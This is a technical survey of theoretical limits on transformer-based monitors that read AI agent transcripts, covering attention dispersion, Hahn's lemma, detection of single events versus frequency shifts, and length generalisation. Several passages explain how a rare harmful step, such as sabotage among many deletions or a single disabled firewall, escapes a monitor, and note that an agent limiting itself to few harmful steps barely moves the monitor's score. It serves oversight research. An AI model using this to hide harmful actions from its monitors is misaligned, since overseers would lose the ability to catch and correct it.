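If a network sums instead of averaging, whether its output converges depends on the function it applies to the sum. The 2023 law shows that activations with an upper and a lower limit restore convergence. *A logical approach to concentration* (Benedikt and Zhukovskii, 2026) gives an example where a Lipschitz function does not. A random graph with 1,000 nodes and r = 1/2 has 249,750 links on average, with a typical deviation of about 350, or 0.14%. As the graph grows, this percentage shrinks but the absolute deviation increases. Since the sine function repeats every 6.28, the sine of the number of links never settles.

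Benedikt and Zhukovskii therefore require functions for which a small percentage change in the input causes at most a proportional percentage change in the output. With such functions, every term built from sums, averages, maxima and minima concentrates, meaning its ratio to its expected value tends to 1. Under somewhat stronger conditions, every bounded term converges to a constant.

The maximum, like the average, converges on dense graphs. In their 2025 paper on first-order logic with averaging, Adam-Day and colleagues prove this with a simple argument. If each node has a 1% chance of coming close to the highest possible value, the probability that none of 1,000 nodes does is about 1 in 23,000. The maximum over a large random graph is therefore almost always close to the highest value an ordinary node can produce.

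On sparse graphs, a term that uses a maximum as well as averages can stay random as the graph grows. For example, a term that is 1 if the graph contains a triangle and 0 otherwise has no constant limit, because the probability of a triangle tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The 2025 paper proved that the distribution of every such term converges, although the term itself need not converge to a constant. It left open the case where the link probability is n⁻ᵅ for an α between 0 and 1. Benedikt and Zhukovskii have since proved convergence to a constant for all irrational α, the same values for which the zero-one law holds.

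Rounding is also a jump, and some of the fixed-precision transformers that Li and Cotterell studied depend on it. They can detect whether the first event of a transcript was a failed call, and on random transcripts that verdict is as uncertain as a coin toss at every length. In exact arithmetic, a position whose score is 20 below the top has a relative weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so about 485 million such positions would together have the same weight as one top-scoring position. In 16-bit arithmetic, each of these weights rounds to zero, so their sum stays zero and the head can keep all its attention on the first event.

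### Position encodings and dependent tokens

Position encodings make otherwise identical tokens different, so the argument for independent tokens no longer applies directly. For example, the distance penalty in the construction for the since property makes a head give most of its weight to the most recent reading or approval. The head's output at the last position depends on which of the two came last, so it stays random however long the transcript is. But if the monitor averages these outputs over all positions, the score converges again, because the frequency of every short pattern in a random sequence tends to a fixed value.

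Other encodings change the limit without preventing convergence. *From Small to Large* (Alokhina and Li, 2025) treats an input as a random sample from an underlying source, such as points from a surface or nodes from an infinite graph. Its transformers give each pair of tokens an encoding of their relationship. If this encoding converges as the sample grows, the output converges to what the transformer would compute on the whole source. Encodings based on random walks satisfy this condition, while those based on shortest paths do not. Apart from logarithmic factors and the encoding's own error, the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/(D+2)), where n is the number of tokens and D is the source's dimension. For a one-dimensional source, halving the bound therefore takes eight times as many tokens.

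The limit in this result depends on the source, so a network can still distinguish inputs from different sources. Likewise, A(q) in the attention formula changes if the distribution of X does. For example, a monitor could give long transcripts in which 10% of calls fail a different score from those in which 30% fail. Its output is constant only across typical transcripts from the same process, and an agent doing something harmful may not produce a typical transcript.

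Real transcripts also violate the independence assumption because each token depends on earlier ones. *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* examines the extreme case in which a transformer reads only its own output. Raising the softmax temperature makes the softmax flatter, and for each transformer in the class the paper studies, there is a temperature above which the proportions of generated tokens converge to the same limit from any starting text. But no single temperature is high enough for all of these transformers. The token frequencies in such a model's output are therefore not guaranteed to settle, even if the monitor reading it uses attention that only computes averages.

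### Scores that grow with length

The convergence argument also assumes that attention scores stay within fixed bounds as the transcript grows. Suppose that one token scores higher than all the others by at least g, and that the network multiplies every score by β. The top token's share of the attention is then at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\beta g}},$$

which stays at or above one half if β is at least ln(n − 1)/g. With a gap of 1, β has to be about 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.1 for 500,000. A multiplier that grows with the logarithm of the length is therefore enough to keep one token from disappearing into the average.

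Some long-context models already use such a multiplier. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified model and identify log n as the critical growth rate for the multiplier. If it grows more slowly, all tokens collapse towards a single direction. If it grows faster, each token attends only to itself, so the layer no longer combines information from different positions. Chen, Lin and colleagues say this result justifies the scaling in Qwen, a family of language models, and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context.

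According to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026), the right rate depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum. Earlier analyses found rates from √(log n) to (log n)², and the paper's theory attributes the differences to different patterns of scores. At the critical rate in the model of *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), a finite number of tokens closest to the query share the attention, however long the input becomes. The head then behaves like a lookup of a few tokens, and the law of large numbers no longer applies.

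## Single events and shifts in frequency in a long transcript

A network that averages gives nearly the same score to almost all long random transcripts from one source, but a monitor usually has to find one bad step in one particular transcript. In softmax transformers, a single step can change the output only by a limited amount, and that limit shrinks as the transcript grows, whether or not the transcript is random. But a lasting change in how often something happens gets easier to detect in longer transcripts.

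### Hahn's lemma

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing one token of an n-token input moves a softmax transformer's final vector at the last position by at most C/n. The constant C depends on the weights and the number of layers, but not on n. The lemma has four conditions:

- The number of layers is fixed.
- All vectors and attention scores stay within fixed bounds, however long the input is.
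- The feedforward layers are Lipschitz.
- The changed token is not the last one, since the network reads that token's vector directly.

A monitor that reads a transcript followed by a fixed instruction meets the last condition for every token of the transcript.

The proof goes layer by layer. If all attention scores lie between −A and A, softmax gives any one token a weight of at most e²ᴬ/(n − 1). In the first layer, the changed token's own vector may change by an amount that does not shrink as n grows, but the vectors at other positions change only through attention, so they change by at most a constant over n. In the next layer, each of these other positions averages one large change, with a weight of order 1/n, and many changes of order 1/n. Its total change is still of order 1/n, with a larger constant.

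This matters most for properties such as "the number of failed calls is even", where switching any single call between success and failure changes the correct answer. As the transcript gets longer, the transformer's output probabilities for the two answers approach each other. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each token, can avoid this by flipping one stored bit at every failed call.

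Hahn's proof assumes that every position can attend to the whole input. With masking, the positions just after the changed token attend to few others, so they change more, which adds logarithmic factors to the bound. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) gives a similar bound for replacing a whole opening passage. If the passage has at most h tokens, the vector j tokens later changes by at most a constant times h/jᵘ, for any power u below 1. The factor h matters because a harmful command usually takes up dozens of tokens.

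The lemma can still apply when a monitor writes out its reasoning. If the monitor samples m tokens before its verdict, a single event changes the probability of anything it might write by at most about mC/n, where C is a constant and n is the transcript length. To keep the event's effect from shrinking, m has to grow with the transcript. This bound doesn't hold for a monitor that always writes the most likely token, because a tiny difference in probability can change which token that is.

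The lemma implies little about any particular length, as Hahn acknowledges. For any maximum length, some transformer is correct on all inputs up to that length, though it may need more layers, more heads or larger weights as the maximum increases. The constants can also be very large. With scores between −10 and 10, e²ᴬ is about 485 million, so the bound does not restrict a token's weight in a transcript of 500,000 tokens.

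### Correct verdicts with almost no confidence

A small difference in a classifier's output can still determine its verdict. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer that correctly decides whether a string of bits of any length contains an odd number of 1s. It answers "odd" when its output probability exceeds one half. For strings of 1,000 bits, with the construction's free constant set to 1, that probability is about 0.5000004 if the number of 1s is odd and 0.4999996 if it is even.

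Layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by √(variance + ε), can restore the confidence. If ε is zero, the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0) gives the same output for every positive s, however small, so a final layer can turn any correct verdict into a confident one. Hahn's lemma does not apply in this case because the operation is not Lipschitz when ε is zero.

However, every implementation that Chiang and Cholak knew of uses a small positive ε for numerical stability. With their value of 10⁻⁵, one normalisation can magnify a difference by at most 1/√ε, or about 316, and because this limit is a constant, the lemma applies again. In their experiments, normalisation with a positive ε raised the network's confidence, but it still fell towards that of a coin toss as the strings grew.

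The other tokens are a further difficulty. In a hand-built network, they can contribute exactly zero, so a very small weight on the right token is enough. Training is unlikely to produce exact zeros. Chiang and Cholak therefore analyse a head that should report whether the first bit is a 1, but in which every other bit also contributes. The first bit has an attention score of c and the rest have a score of 0. If k of the n positions hold a 1, the output has the same sign as

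$$\pm\tfrac12\,(e^c - 1) + \left(k - \tfrac{n}{2}\right),$$

with a plus if the first bit is a 1 and a minus otherwise. The head is right on every string only if c > ln(n − 1).

The head works on longer strings if they are random, because k then typically differs from n/2 by only about √n/2. If eᶜ is 1,000, the head is always right up to 1,000 positions, and on random strings it is right about 99.9% of the time at 100,000 positions and about 84% of the time at a million. A string chosen to make the head fail can do so at just over 1,000 positions.

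### How softmax attention spreads out

Suppose that a harmful event has an attention score D above that of every other token, and that the other n − 1 tokens share the same score. The event's weight is

$$\frac{e^D}{e^D + n - 1}.$$

As in the calculation for score multipliers, the event keeps half of the attention if D is ln(n − 1).

| Tokens (n) | Weight when D = 10 | D needed for half the weight |
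|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect dispersion and proves that a transformer with a finite set of possible input vectors cannot avoid it. Each layer is continuous and turns bounded vectors into bounded vectors, so the attention scores are bounded too. Once the input is long enough, every weight in every head that attends to the whole input falls below any chosen level. The result does not apply to the construction for the since property, because its distance penalty produces scores with no lower bound. Rotary position encodings, which many language models use, rotate the vectors without lengthening them, so the scores stay bounded and the result still applies.

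How soon attention disperses depends on a head's spread, the difference between its highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two small Google models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the larger model, Gemma 7B, the average spread was 5.8 and the widest was 32.7. With a spread of 5.8, no token can get more than about 8% of the attention at 4,000 tokens, or 0.07% at 500,000. With a spread of 32.7, the formula gives no useful limit on a token's share at any transcript length a monitor will read. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether the few sharpest heads of a large model disperse at realistic lengths.

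Harmless commands that score close to a harmful one can reduce its share of the weight more than transcript length does. If 100 harmless commands each score 2 below the harmful one, each has 0.135 times its weight, and together they have 13.5 times its weight. The harmful command's share is then at most 7%, even if every other token scores far lower. For example, a coding transcript may contain hundreds of deletions, only one of which is sabotage.

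To test dispersion, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report one of its features. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. The items came from the same distribution at every size, so the largest ones were closer together in larger sets. The decline reflects these smaller gaps as well as the number of items, so an event unlike anything else in the transcript would be easier to find.

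Sharpening a network's attention after training does not help much. Veličković and colleagues lowered the softmax temperature whenever a head's attention was too spread out, which has the same effect as scaling up all its scores. Accuracy at 16,384 items rose only from 12.4% to 14.0%. At a temperature of zero, a head attends only to the top-scoring item, which does not help if that item is the wrong one. The method worked better when Gemma 2B could adapt to it during fine-tuning, improving results on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks.

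### Length-scaled scores and sparse attention

When Chiang and Cholak multiplied the scores by log n, their networks learned the first-bit task from strings as short as 10 bits and were perfect on strings of 1,000 bits. Without this change, networks trained on 10-bit strings did little better than chance. On English–Vietnamese translation, the change made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths. When the training sentences had at most 20 tokens and the test sentences were longer, it raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4.

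Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, found the same rule by experiment. He let a language model learn a separate multiplier for every input length n, and the learned values followed a logarithmic curve. His method, SSMax, multiplies scores by s log n, with s learned for each head. As n grows, the top token's weight tends to 1 if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1/s, and to 0 if its score exceeds the lowest by less than 1/s.

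Nakanishi tested this with models trained on 1,024 tokens that had to retrieve a seven-digit number from a long text. Models with SSMax retrieved it fairly accurately at about ten times the training length, while ordinary models failed beyond short lengths. But he also changed the position encoding of all the models without retraining them, which made the ordinary model worse even on short texts. SSMax may therefore not explain the whole difference. Adding SSMax after training helped much less than training with it from the start, so a monitor built on an existing model would get only part of the benefit.

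Scaling has helped newer designs too. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) describes a model that combines softmax attention with a kind that needs less compute. Without scaling, the model had limited ability to retrieve a planted fact from texts longer than those it was trained on. A constant multiplier of 1.5 improved retrieval, and a logarithmic one improved it more.

Sparse attention instead gives irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so that adding more of them changes nothing. The function entmax does this by computing a threshold from the scores and ignoring every token below it. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, combined it with a multiplier that each head learns and that can depend on the length, and called the result ASEntmax. They compared four methods on looking up stored items, retrieving a planted fact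 and copying a sequence:

| Attention | Lookup at 65,000 tokens, trained on 64 | Planted fact at 16,000, trained on 2,000 | Harder planted fact at 8,000, trained on 2,000 | Copying at 4,096, trained on 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| SSMax | 26.7% | 75.2% | 14.8% | 95.8% |
| Entmax | 9.3% | 1.2% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| ASEntmax | 95.3% | 97.4% | 25.4% | 86.6% |

Entmax alone is little better than softmax at these lengths, so its exact zeros help mainly when combined with scaling. All four methods failed completely at sorting sequences eight times longer than those in training. Exact zeros are also risky for a monitor, because a harmful step that falls below the threshold in every head has no effect on the score.

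Dispersion is only one cause of missed events. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained transformers to remember the last bit stored by a "write" instruction while ignoring the intervening text. The since property needs the same kind of memory. The transformers made occasional errors both when relevant instructions were rare, as dispersion predicts, and when those instructions were frequent. Training that encouraged sharper attention cut the errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them. A small recurrent network made no errors in any of 100 training runs.

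### Telling apart two transcripts, one event or two sources

Whether a longer transcript helps or hurts a monitor depends on what the monitor has to distinguish. A source here is any random process that produces transcripts, such as an agent with a certain goal working on a certain kind of task. A monitor might have to tell apart two typical transcripts from the same source, spot one event that someone planted in a transcript, or decide which of two sources a transcript came from.

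Suppose a monitor gives each event a value and averages the values (mean pooling). If the values are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of n values has standard deviation 1/√n.

The averages of two ordinary transcripts differ by about 1.4/√n, which is 0.045 at 1,000 events and 0.0014 at a million. This difference is almost never exactly zero, but it is entirely noise. Convergence to a constant limits a classifier's ability to tell ordinary transcripts apart, which matters for properties such as "the number of failed calls is even", where two typical transcripts can require opposite verdicts.

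A planted event worth 50 moves the average by 50/n, which is 50/√n standard deviations. A source whose mean value is higher by 0.01 moves the average by 0.01 at every length, which is 0.01√n standard deviations. In the table, the threshold is set so that 1% of ordinary transcripts trigger a false alarm, and the noise in the average follows a normal distribution:

| Events | One event worth 50: standard deviations | Caught | Shift of 0.01: standard deviations | Caught |
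|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 23% | 0.3 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3% | 1.0 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 1.5% | 3.2 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 1.1% | 10 | Nearly 100% |

In a transcript of a million events, the monitor detects the planted event barely more often than it raises a false alarm, but it almost always detects a shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation. Convergence makes the shift easier to detect because the noise around each source's constant shrinks as the transcript grows.

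Repeated misbehaviour falls between a single event and a shift in frequency. In a transcript of a million events, 60 events that each add 50 to the total would move the average by three standard deviations. An agent that limits itself to ten such harmful steps would move it by only half a standard deviation.

The figures for the shift are optimistic because they hold only if all harmless sessions have the same mean. A codebase with many broken tests produces more failures than a tidy one, whatever the agent intends. If such differences give the session means a standard deviation of 0.05, a shift of 0.01 is at most 0.2 standard deviations, however long the transcript. Averaging over many sessions helps, since the mean of 2,500 sessions has a standard deviation of only about 0.001. The average can show that an agent's behaviour has changed across a deployment, but not which session to investigate.

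### A floor for every monitor

Some errors do not depend on the monitor's architecture. The total variation distance (TV) between the visible records of a harmless source and those of a harmful one is the largest difference, over all sets of records, in the probability that a record falls in the set. A monitor raises an alarm on some set of records, so its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV, as *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) points out. If TV is 0.1, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 11% of harmful records.

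*The Oversight Gap* (2026) states the same limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful records that a monitor blocks and the share of harmless ones that it approves:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

A monitor reaches this limit if it blocks exactly the records that are more probable under the harmful source. If both sources produce the same distribution of visible records, TV is zero and every monitor has an average error of one half, however long the transcript is. This could happen if an agent sends a file to an outside address and only a contract that never appears in the log shows whether the recipient is allowed to have it.

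The limit also applies to activation probes, because activations are a function of the tokens and the weights. *The Agent Knew* (2026) considers pairs of situations that are identical until one decisive fact appears. Before that point, every monitor has an AUC of exactly 50%, including a probe on the agent's own activations. To catch a violation earlier, a safeguard has to get the fact through another channel before the agent acts.

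The floor helps to distinguish missing evidence from evidence that the monitor failed to use. With mean pooling and a million events, the best threshold gives a balanced accuracy of about 51% for the planted event. But the event's value is 50 standard deviations above normal, which would almost never happen by chance, so TV is close to 1 and another monitor could be right almost every time. Taking the maximum instead of the mean would preserve the event, although false alarms become more of a problem as the transcript grows. *The Oversight Gap* calls the difference between the limit and a monitor's actual accuracy the signal that the monitor "threw away".

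### Transcripts that depend on their own history

The calculation for mean pooling assumes that agent transcripts are random in this simple sense and made up of independent events. Neither assumption is true, but Hahn's lemma, the dispersion formula and the total-variation floor don't depend on them.

Some dependence between events only adds noise. If events come in stretches of about 100 with nearly the same value, a million events contain only about 10,000 independent ones, and the noise in the average is ten times larger. The shift of 0.01 is then one standard deviation of that noise instead of ten, and the planted event's effect is 0.005 standard deviations instead of 0.05. A longer transcript still makes the shift easier to detect, but the monitor needs 100 times as many events to detect it equally well.

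Feedback is more serious, because an agent reads its own earlier output. In the one-layer transformer without position encodings that *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* analyses, attention depends only on the current token and on how often each token has occurred. After t tokens, one more changes these frequencies by only about 1/t, so for a while the model behaves as if they were fixed. Over such a stretch, it generates tokens with long-run frequencies π*(P), which depend on the frequencies P in the history. The history then drifts towards them:

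$$\frac{dP}{ds} = \pi^*(P) - P, \qquad s \approx \ln t.$$

The variable s grows with the logarithm of the length, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens allows as much drift as going from 100,000 to a million. The paper extends this description to deeper transformers with rotary encodings by tracking the distribution of stored attention vectors instead of token counts.

The paper's simplest example has two tokens, A and B. If x is the share of A minus the share of B, then

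$$\frac{dx}{ds} = \tanh\left(\frac{a}{\tau}\,x\right) - x,$$

where a measures how strongly the model repeats what is already common and τ is the sampling temperature. When τ is above a, the shares always approach one half. When τ is below a, there are two stable outcomes. With a/τ = 2, the text ends up with about 98% A or 98% B, and chance in the early tokens can decide which. One source then has two constants, so a monitor that compares frequencies could mistake two runs of the same agent for two different agents.

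In the paper's example of frequencies that never settle, each of three tokens becomes less likely when the next one in a cycle is common. If this effect is strong enough, the frequencies keep circling. At the strength the paper plots, the text grows to about 22 times its length over one full cycle near the balance point. The average over a transcript therefore depends on where the transcript stops, and a longer transcript does not give a more reliable average.

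These examples concern models that read only their own output. Tool results and user messages keep adding outside information to a real agent's transcript, which might stop such feedback or start it. Monitor designers would need to test which happens for each agent, and could begin by checking whether repeated runs of the same task produce similar averages.

Feedback can also make a single event easier to find. If an injected instruction early in a session changes what the agent does from then on, it causes a shift in frequency that a monitor can detect better as the transcript grows. An agent that disables a firewall once and then returns to its task causes no such shift, so the monitor has to find that one step.

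## What training on short transcripts guarantees on longer ones

Whether a monitor finds a particular step in a transcript depends on its trained weights, and developers often train monitors on inputs much shorter than the longest ones they will read. Length generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. For some properties, theorems guarantee it once the training inputs are long enough. The required length is usually unknown, and for one broad class of transformers no algorithm can compute it.

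### Rules that agree on short transcripts

Suppose a monitor should learn the since property but instead learns to flag an upload if readings outnumber approvals so far. This simpler rule gives the correct answer on every session in which readings and approvals alternate, starting with a reading, as they do in many short sessions. In a longer session, an agent might get 20 approvals for various things, read one more secret without approval, and then make an upload that the simpler rule fails to flag.

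Some rules agree on all short transcripts but differ on longer ones. For example, "flag if more than 10,000 calls failed" and "never flag" give the same verdict on every transcript with up to 10,000 calls, so no amount of training data within that length can distinguish them. How a classifier generalises to longer transcripts therefore depends on which weights training favours among those that fit the data equally well.

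### A guarantee for an idealised learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for one idealised way of choosing the weights. For each length n, the procedure starts with all transformers that accept up to n tokens and keeps those that match the target on every input of length n/2 or less. From these, it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. Complexity is a sum that includes the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights and a penalty on attention based only on position. This penalty discourages links between positions too far apart to have occurred together in training.

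Repeating this for every n gives an infinite sequence of transformers. To reason about all of them at once, Huang and colleagues introduce the limit transformer, a mathematical construct with unlimited input length and fixed-precision weights. It may use position only through a signal that repeats with a fixed period and through relations between tokens within a fixed distance of each other.

If a limit transformer of this kind computes the target, then for all n above some threshold, the learner's choice after training on inputs up to length n/2 is correct on all inputs up to length n. This is because bounded complexity leaves only finitely many limit transformers to consider, and each wrong one differs from the target on some input. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a difference for every wrong candidate, only correct ones remain. The factor of two is arbitrary, and the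 proof does not establish how long the training inputs must be.

Every C-RASP program, including those that use the two permitted kinds of positional information, has a matching limit transformer, so the guarantee covers everything these programs can express. It does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers, because a limit transformer's computations in the second half of an input of length N can use only about log N bits of information from the first half.

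Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on 17 regular languages and eight algorithmic tasks, training transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 50 symbols and testing them on up to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers found a C-RASP program and failed on the four for which they proved that none exists. Copying generalised only when no symbol in the string repeated. The researchers chose training settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100, so only the results for lengths 101 to 150 are independent of those choices. The increase from 50 to 150 symbols is also much smaller than one from 10,000 tokens to 500,000.

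### How long the training inputs must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first explicit lengths for limit transformers, with one or two layers. Their argument is that for any long input there is a short one on which both the learned network and the target behave almost the same. If the two agree on all short inputs, they must nearly agree on the long one. For one layer with finite precision, a sufficient length is of the same order as the larger of

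$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta^7 \left(\frac{L\,\tau\,|\Sigma|^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^2,$$

where p is the number of bits, γ the smallest gap between different attention scores, L the size of the weights, Δ the period of the position signal, |Σ| the number of token types, τ the distance that local relations can span and ε the permitted error. In the second term, halving the error quadruples the length, and doubling the number of token types multiplies it by 64. These are upper bounds, and real tasks may need far less. In experiments on simple counting tasks, the error levelled off as test inputs grew, and it levelled off lower when the training inputs were longer.

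Izzo and colleagues also point out that no such bound on average error can exist if long inputs contain tokens that short ones never do. This is a problem for monitors because coding software compacts an agent's history only in long sessions, so a monitor trained on short sessions may never have seen a compaction summary.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, March 2026) proved that no algorithm can take the size of a C-RASP program and compute a training length that guarantees generalization to longer inputs, even if the program nests counts only two deep. The same is true of transformers with two or more layers that round numbers everywhere except inside attention.

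The proof uses equations whose unknowns are whole numbers. For any system of such equations, there is a C-RASP program that accepts only records whose symbol counts solve it, for example records in which the number of x's times the number of y's equals the number of z's. A second program rejects every record. If the system has a solution, the two programs first disagree on a record whose symbol counts are a solution, and that record may be extremely long. If there is no solution, they never disagree. Anyone who could compute a sufficient training length could therefore decide whether the system has a solution by checking all records up to that length. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations.

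A sufficient length still exists for each program size, but the length needed for the worst program of that size grows faster than any computable function. Yang and colleagues note that for programs with one level of counting, including majority, Chen, Ma and Li had already found a bound in 2025 that is only polynomial in the program's constants.

If the transformer also rounds inside attention, there is a computable bound on how long transcripts must be to tell any two different rules apart, and it is exponential in the size of the network. The bound cannot be improved in general, because a one-layer network with p bits can flag transcripts in which an event occurs at least 2ᵖ times, and only transcripts with at least 2ᵖ events can distinguish that rule from one that never flags.

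### How many transcripts, and how long

A bound on length alone assumes that the learner sees every input up to that length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the number of examples needed, partly to explain a puzzling experimental result. For any fixed k, C-RASP can express "the number of failed calls is even and at most k" by listing the even numbers up to k, yet transformers fail to generalise on this task even with k around 50. Zetzsche and colleagues proved that, for two fragments of C-RASP, the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the program. The list of even numbers has a size proportional to k, so the bound is exponential in k. "More than k calls failed" needs only the number k, which takes about log k digits, so its bound is polynomial in k. These upper bounds are consistent with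 the failure on even counts but do not prove that it had to happen.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combined both quantities in October 2026, for fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. Suppose an automaton reads a record and tracks whether the learned network and the target have disagreed. As with the past-only fragment of LTL, it never returns to a state it has left, so every path through it makes at most some number C of moves. If the training set has N random records of up to K events, drawn from s event types, then on longer random records the error is at most

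$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N \cdot \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C]}.$$

B grows with the size of the networks. The probability in the denominator is the chance of at least C successes in K tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. A record of K events has at least this chance of taking the automaton to a state it can never leave.

With four event types and C = 10, this probability is zero below 10 events, about one in a million at 10 events, and at least one half at 40. Lengthening the records from 10 events to 40 therefore reduces the number needed by a factor of at least 500,000. Beyond 40 events, extra length can at most double the probability, so adding records helps more than lengthening them. In experiments on three families of tasks, tested at five times the training length, longer training records also greatly reduced the number needed. The bounds contain constants too large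 to give a usable length for any actual monitor, but they suggest that training only on short transcripts is a poor use of a fixed token budget.

### Inputs sampled from a source

The bounds so far ask for the right verdict on particular records. Alokhina and Li bound the error for a different task, in which each input is a random sample of n tokens from one of several sources and the correct label depends only on the source. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the gap between training error and expected error is at most

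$$n^{-1/(D+2)} + n^{-\rho} + \frac{2^{\Gamma}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The first term is the sampling error described earlier, for a source of dimension D. In the other two, ρ measures how quickly the position encoding settles as the sample grows, Γ is the number of sources, and m is the number of training examples. The first two terms shrink as inputs get longer, but the third shrinks only as m grows. For a network fixed in advance, the first term would be n^(−1/2). It is larger here because the bound holds for all permitted weights at once, including those that training selects.

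To test the rate, Alokhina and Li trained one-layer transformers to maximize the difference between their outputs on a sample and on a very large reference input. The error shrank as n^(−0.38) on graphs and n^(−0.29) on point clouds, slightly faster than the predicted n^(−1/3) and n^(−1/4). The guarantee requires independent tokens and Lipschitz functions, and its constant includes a factor of 16^(K+1) for K layers, which exceeds 10¹⁵ at 12 layers. Alokhina and Li leave language to future work. For monitors, the result is relevant to lasting shifts in behaviour, since a single planted event does not change the distribution that tokens are drawn from.

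### Learning occurrence by gradient descent

All these guarantees apply to learners that find weights to fit the data, by whatever method. Real training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) ask whether gradient descent can learn occurrence, the simplest of the example properties.

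Their alphabet has d symbols, and the label of a word is +1 if it contains a target symbol that the learner does not know in advance, and −1 otherwise. Word lengths have no upper limit but follow a geometric distribution with mean d − 1, which makes exactly half of the words positive. The network has one attention head, no position encodings and the output

$$f(w) = \sum_{i} \beta_i\, \gamma_i(w) - 1,$$

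where γᵢ is the share of attention that goes to symbol i and βᵢ is that symbol's output weight. The ideal network puts nearly all its attention on the target whenever it is present, with an output weight of 2 for the target and 0 for everything else.

Training only the attention fails for some target, and so does training only the output weights. Taking one gradient step on the attention, starting from uniform, and then training the output weights also fails. If all output weights are equal, moving attention from one symbol to another does not change the output, so the attention gets no gradient. If the weights differ at random, the gradient mostly follows those random differences.

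The output weights have to be trained before the attention. One step on the output weights raises the target's weight above the others, because words that contain the target have positive labels. One large step on the attention then moves it to the target, and further training of the output weights reduces the remaining error. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that this procedure reaches any desired average error for every target, with a number of examples roughly proportional to d log d for a fixed error. When they trained both parts together with 50 symbols, the output weights still separated first. The attention began to move only around step 31 and was nearly settled by step 127.

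They compared the plans on 12,500 training words for the first two tasks in the table, and on 2,046 short strings for the third. The figures are average test accuracy over 50 runs:

| Training plan | Target occurs | Two targets both occur | First and last symbols match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and output together | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Attention only | 50% | 94% | 51% |
| Output only | 86% | 75% | 50% |
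| Attention, then output | 76% | 91% | 50% |
| Output, then attention | 100% | 87% | 50% |
| Output, attention, output | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The second task is an exception, possibly because its network had four heads, and random output weights may already have favoured a target in some of them. The order of training may matter less with more heads.

"Unbounded" also needs a qualification. With 50 symbols, the average word has 49, and only about one in 30,000 has more than 500. The test words come from the same distribution, so the experiment does not test generalisation to longer inputs. The theorem bounds the average error, which very long words hardly affect. A target attention score that exceeds the others by ln 20,000 is enough for an average error of 0.1. With that margin, a single target in a word of more than about 20,000 symbols gets less than half of the attention, so the output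 is negative even with ideal output weights, and the network misses the target.

### What the theory predicts for the seven properties

For a monitor trained on short transcripts and used on long ones, the predictions are:

| Property | C-RASP program? | Prediction on longer transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Yes | Correct if training transcripts were long enough |
| Order | Yes | Correct if training transcripts were long enough |
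| Since | No | Errors, especially after long gaps or repeated readings and approvals |
| Majority | Yes | Correct if training transcripts were long enough, with near-ties hardest |
| Matching | Only for a limited set of identifiers | Errors when identifiers are long or numerous |
| Tracking | No | Errors after more swaps than in training |
| Reachability | No | Errors when there are many files or functions |

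Occurrence and order need no positional information, so Huang and colleagues' guarantee holds for both even without position encodings. The guarantee also assumes that attention scores grow with the logarithm of the transcript's length. Without this scaling, attention can still disperse. Majority also needs attention precise enough to represent counts.

The since property requires the monitor to determine which of two kinds of event came last. It was one of the four languages on which the transformers failed. The distance penalty described earlier solves it, but that penalty keeps growing with distance, whereas a limit transformer's local relations cannot extend beyond a fixed distance. Suitable weights may therefore exist in a deployed model, but the theory gives no reason to expect that training on short transcripts will produce them.

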